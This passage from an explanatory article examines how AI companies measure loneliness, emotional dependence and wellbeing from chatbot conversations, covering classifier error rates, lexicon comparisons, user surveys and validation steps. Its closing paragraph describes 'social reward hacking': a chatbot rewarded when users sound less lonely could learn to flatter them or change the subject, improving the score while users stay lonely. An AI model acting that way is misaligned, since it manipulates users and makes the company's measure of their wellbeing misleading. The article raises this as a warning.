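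The result for loneliness is encouraging, but Phang and colleagues describe it only as a consistent trend, which doesn't show how well the labels would work for any one person. The other two results are disappointing, since two of the five broad classifiers target dependence and problematic use by name. Almost everyone scored close to the minimum for problematic use, which may have left too little variation for the labels to track. That explanation fits dependence less well, because dependence scores varied nearly as much as loneliness scores. People who depend on a chatbot may seldom type anything that shows it.

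The assigned topics also affected the labels. People asked to discuss personal matters, such as their most treasured memory, triggered the classifiers more often than the other groups. But at equal usage time, they ended the study with less emotional dependence and problematic use than people who chose their own topics. So a classifier's score, like a word count, can rise just because the subject changed.

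Time spent with the chatbot was more informative about dependence. Fang and colleagues found that people who used it longer each day reported more dependence, problematic use and loneliness at the end of the study, even after accounting for their earlier answers. The researchers did not assign usage time at random, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but a company can record usage time without reading any conversations.

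OpenAI also compared labels with survey answers outside the trial, for about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they sought support or expressed affection. This is reasonable evidence that the labels reflect how people relate to the chatbot, but the survey had no question about life satisfaction. The respondents were also self-selected, through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website.

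### False positives in long conversations

In the trial, the program ran the narrow classifiers on one message at a time and flagged a conversation if any of its messages was flagged. Long conversations therefore had more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of messages and its errors are independent. It will wrongly flag about 10 percent of conversations with 10 messages, but 63 percent of conversations with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error alone could make them look more emotional than light users.

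Phang and colleagues tested a correction. For a conversation with *N* classified messages, of which *m* are positive, they calculated the chance that a random sample of *K* messages would include at least one positive:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages out of *N*. If *K* is 10, a 100-message conversation with one positive message scores 0.10 instead of 1, and one with ten positive messages scores 0.67. After this correction, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but these users still triggered the classifiers more than light users did, so the bias explained only part of the difference.

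The correction makes sense for comparing averages, but it would be dangerous in a safety system. If a user mentions a plan to kill herself once in 100 messages, her conversation scores 0.10, the same as a conversation with a single false alarm.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied a similar method to about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Claude labelled 2.9 percent of them "affective", meaning personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

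Anthropic published more about its checks than OpenAI did about EmoClassifiers. According to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations that users had consented to share. Their labels matched Claude's in 84.3 percent of cases for the type of conversation and 93.9 percent for whether it was a request for content, such as a blog post.

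These figures are good but can't confirm the 2.9 percent. If 2 percent of conversations were affective, and Claude found nine in ten of them but also mislabeled 1 percent of the rest, it would label 2.8 percent of conversations as affective, and about a third of those would be mislabeled. A sample of 100 is too small to detect a 1 percent error rate, because even if the raters had found no mistakes, the true rate could have been as high as 3 percent.

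Anthropic also had Claude rate the sentiment of users' first three and last three messages in conversations where the user sent at least six. In conversations involving advice, coaching, counseling or companionship, people typically sounded slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic says this analysis captures "only expressed language", not emotional states, and that the structure of a conversation could produce the change. Someone who opens with a problem and then discusses solutions will sound less negative, even if she feels no better.

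Expressed emotion can be very different from wellbeing. The sentiment prompt instructs Claude to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. It gives the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which Claude should rate as positive. This is a defensible way to define sentiment, but a company that used the score to measure wellbeing would count a possible warning of suicide as a sign that the user was doing well.

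Differing definitions also make measurements hard to compare. A later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations found that about 6 percent sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan. That is twice the earlier figure, but it includes questions about job offers and personal finance, which might not count as affective, so we can't conclude that emotional use doubled.

OpenAI's best-known estimates date from October 2025. Besides rates for suicidal intent and for psychosis or mania, the company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the newsletter Platformer reported. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI called the numbers rough and said the categories overlap, so the rates can't be added together.

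Estimates of something so rare depend heavily on false alarms. If a detector flags 0.15 percent of users, the true rate is

(0.15% − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a classifier flags 0.15 percent of cases and detects 90 percent of the true ones, the true rate is 0.156 percent with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, but 0.056 percent with a false alarm rate of 0.10 percent. A company would need to check tens of thousands of ordinary users' conversations to tell these two possibilities apart.

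OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the 0.15 percent rate had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described changes that help the chatbot notice subtle signs of risk that emerge over time. If OpenAI also counted those signs in its statistics, the rate would rise even if users were no worse off.

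### Lexicons and models on the same text

There is little direct evidence that language models detect distress better than lexicons. The most useful comparison is *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, which used recordings of 1,108 visits to primary care clinics. Of the patients, 253 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it to estimate, as an experienced psychiatrist would, the probability that each patient was at high risk of depression. They also trained a logistic regression on LIWC-22 scores. The table gives the AUROC for each.

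| Text | LIWC-22 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole visit | 0.742 | 0.774 |
| Patient's words only | 0.557 | 0.736 |
| Clinician's words only | 0.534 | 0.743 |

On whole visits the difference is only 0.032, which could be due to chance, since LIWC's result varied by about 0.035 between different splits of the data. LIWC also had the advantage of learning from other visits in the same collection, while GPT-OSS received no examples.

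On the patient's words alone, the closest equivalent to a chatbot user's messages, GPT-OSS seems far better than LIWC. But the LIWC figures for single speakers may be wrong. If the patient's and clinician's words gave independent signals of that strength, combining them should produce an AUROC of about 0.57, not 0.742. The paper also reports an impossible pair of LIWC averages for patients, 13.2 percent positive tone words but only 4.5 percent affect words, although affect includes all positive tone words. Something may have gone wrong when the researchers scored the speakers separately. Still, LIWC reached only 0.591 on ChatGPT users' messages, so it plausibly does poorly with one person's words.

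GPT-OSS did just as well with the clinician's words as with the patient's, so it may have been detecting talk about depression, such as the clinician discussing antidepressants, rather than signs of depression in how the patient spoke. That would be useful in a clinic, but less useful to a chatbot company that wants to find users who haven't mentioned depression.

The other result that seems to favor language models comes from *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, which did not include a lexicon. People answered questions in their own words about their life satisfaction and autonomy, and also completed questionnaires. For life satisfaction, GPT-4's estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.75 and GPT-3.5's at 0.71. Both did better than BERT, an older and smaller language model. For autonomy, GPT-4's correlation was 0.49.

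A correlation of 0.75 is much higher than anything word counts have achieved, but the task was also much easier. Someone who has just explained in her own words how satisfied she is with her life has more or less answered the questionnaire, and a company that can get users to write this can also ask them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. GPT-4's correlation would probably be lower on ordinary chat logs, where people ask for things like a shorter cover letter, since LIWC also did best when people described their feelings on request.

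### Problems that better models won't solve by themselves

Newer models will probably make fewer reading errors than the ones in these studies, some of which are two years old. But they can't detect what the text doesn't show, such as the depression of a man who only asks for help with a spreadsheet formula.

Changing the model or the prompt can also change the results. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers' performance depends on the model that runs them. The primary care study used only one prompt and one model. A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the one that best matches a questionnaire will overestimate that prompt's accuracy, unless she tests it on people whose data she didn't use to choose it.

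Protecting users' privacy can make labels hard to check. OpenAI designed its analysis of ChatGPT conversations so that no person read them, which meant that no person could check whether the classifiers had labelled them correctly. Anthropic checked labels on conversations that users had chosen to share when sending feedback or reporting a bug, but those conversations may not be typical.

Researchers also sometimes check a model against itself. Anthropic tested whether its categories covered all emotional conversations by asking Claude which conversations were emotionally significant, and found that 86 percent of these were in at least one category. This can reveal gaps in the categories, but if Claude regularly misses understated distress, it will miss it both times.

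### The case for keeping a lexicon

Lexicons still have advantages, and the most important is probably transparency. Anyone can trace a LIWC score back to the words that produced it. A researcher can read a classifier's prompt, but not the calculation that led from the prompt to the label. She can ask the model to explain its label, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it.

Counting words is also much cheaper than running a language model. If each of OpenAI's 36 million classifications involved 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), the model would have had to process 36 billion tokens. An ordinary computer can count the words in the same conversations for almost no money.

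LIWC-22 will also give the same file the same score in five years. A company that offers a language model over the internet can change or withdraw it, and even two runs of the same model can give different results. Anthropic, for example, generated its labels with a setting that adds a little randomness, so that if the model gave an unusable answer, a second attempt would be different.

A lexicon can run on a user's own phone, without sending private messages to anyone. Privacy is a weaker argument for lexicons now that open-weight language models can also run locally. The primary care researchers ran GPT-OSS on their own computers so that patients' words never left those machines. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can also keep using the same version. But such a model needs far more computing power than a word list.

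A company can use a classifier as its main measure and a word count as a fixed reference. If the share of conversations the classifier labels as lonely rises by a third on the day of a software update, but the use of loneliness words stays the same, the company should suspect the classifier first. Reading conversations on which the two methods disagree is also an efficient way to find errors in both.

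### What surveys of Character.AI users add

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified companionship use in three ways. They asked 1,131 users their main purpose for using a chatbot, had GPT-4o label the same users' short descriptions of their relationship with a chatbot, and had language models summarize and label the chats that 237 of them donated. They then tested whether each measure was associated with lower wellbeing on a six-question scale.

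| Measure of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient for wellbeing | Significantly worse with heavier use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's stated main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 | Yes |
| Label of the user's description | 51.0% of users | −0.32 | No |
| Labels of donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one such chat | −0.27 | No |

Companionship is linked to lower wellbeing on all three measures, which makes the link more believable. (The coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the one for donated chats is based on the share of each person's chats.) But only users' stated purpose supports the claim that companionship goes with especially low wellbeing among heavy users, so a researcher who had just the labels would not have found this.

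The labels can be right despite the gap between 11.8 and 92.9 percent, because they describe what happened in the chats and the survey question was about why the user was there. Someone who uses Character.AI for entertainment might play out one tender scene in a hundred and still count in the last row. Three people checked samples of the labels and agreed with more than 90 percent of them.

(One of the published figures must be wrong, however. The paper also says that only 47.8 percent of the donors who did not choose companionship as their main purpose had a companionship chat. For 92.9 percent of all donors to have had one, at least 86 percent of them would have had to choose companionship, but about two-thirds seem to have chosen entertainment.)

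Questionnaires can also cover things that never appear in a chat log. Zhang and colleagues identified users with few close friends by asking each user how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. Some users might tell a chatbot this, but not in a form that allows a fair comparison.

The follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using the service. A chat log ends when a user leaves, so a company that relies on text can't know whether these people left because they felt better or worse. The second survey also asked how much time people spent with others in person. Based on the answers, the researchers think companionship use lowers wellbeing by reducing such contact. This indirect effect was small (−0.02 in standardized units), and the answers all came from the same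 survey, so loneliness could also have led people to use the chatbot.

Surveys have their own errors. Nearly 63 percent of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment website. People with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return, so simply comparing the two surveys' averages would make users' wellbeing seem to have fallen. The researchers adjusted for this as far as they could. They also changed the companionship question from a single choice in the first survey to a rating in the second, which makes it harder to tell how much companionship use changed.

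### How to validate a text score

A company that wants to know whether users of its companion app are becoming lonelier can use the same procedure for a word count, a classifier or any other score based on what they type.

Before it sees any scores, the company should write down what it wants to measure, about whom and over what period. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever target the scores match. If it wants to know how lonely users felt in the past week, it must compare the scores with a loneliness questionnaire. Human readers' judgments are enough if it only wants to know how often users write messages that sound lonely, but then it must report the result as a rate of messages, not of lonely people.

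The company should then score only the user's own words, excluding pasted text where possible, and decide how to treat role-play. The classifier may still need to see the chatbot's replies, since "yes, every night" is unclear without the question. EmoClassifiers give the model the earlier messages but have it classify only the last one. The company can also run the classifier on the chatbot's replies alone. If the replies predict loneliness as well as the user's words do, much as the clinicians' words predicted depression, the score may mostly reflect the topic.

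Next, the company needs questionnaire answers from a random sample of users, regardless of what they have been writing about. If 1,000 people answer and 5 percent are severely lonely, it will have 50 lonely users to test the score on. An AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08, which is precise enough to tell a useful score from a useless one but not to choose between two good ones. Phang and colleagues found that most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small minority did so regularly. The company may therefore want to invite more heavy users than a random sample would include and give each of their answers less weight in the averages. It should also set any cutoff with one half of the sample and test it on the other.

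To test whether the score detects change, the company must ask some users the same questions repeatedly, such as weekly for two months, then check whether a user's score rises in the weeks when she reports feeling lonelier than usual. A score that only distinguishes lonely users from others would fail this test.

A classifier's scores also have to correlate with questionnaire answers within each large group of users, such as teenagers, older people, Black users or people writing in a second language. An overall correlation of 0.3 could be 0.4 in one group and zero in another. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 requires about 200 people in each group, so a sample that is large enough overall may be too small to check each group. EmoClassifiers can't yet meet this requirement for most of the world, because OpenAI analysed only English conversations.

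People should also read some of the conversations, with the users' permission, to look for wrong flags and missed cases. Suppose a classifier flags 90,000 of 3 million conversations as lonely. Two readers check 200 of the flagged conversations and find that 160 are right, which suggests about 72,000 correct flags. They also check 200 of the other 2.91 million and find one lonely conversation. That suggests about 14,600 missed conversations, but with so small a sample the true number could be from about 400 to 80,000. The classifier may be finding nearly all lonely conversations or fewer than half. To narrow that range, the company needs to read many more unflagged conversations than flagged ones, even though few of them will be lonely.

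A score that passes these tests can stop working when the company changes either the classifier or the chatbot. To check a new classifier, the company should run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations. If the old version flags 3.0 percent and the new one 3.6 percent, switching classifiers would by itself raise the published rate by a fifth. A new chatbot is harder to check for, because it may ask different questions and so change what users write. The company then needs fresh questionnaire answers. It should also repeat the questionnaire from time to time even if it has changed nothing, because users' habits change too.

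Finally, the company should not train the chatbot to improve the score. Phang and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses flattery or other social cues to influence users in ways that serve its training goal. If the company rewards the chatbot when users sound less lonely, it may learn to change the subject when someone mentions an empty weekend, or to coax users into typing "thanks, I feel better". The score would then improve while users stayed as lonely as before.
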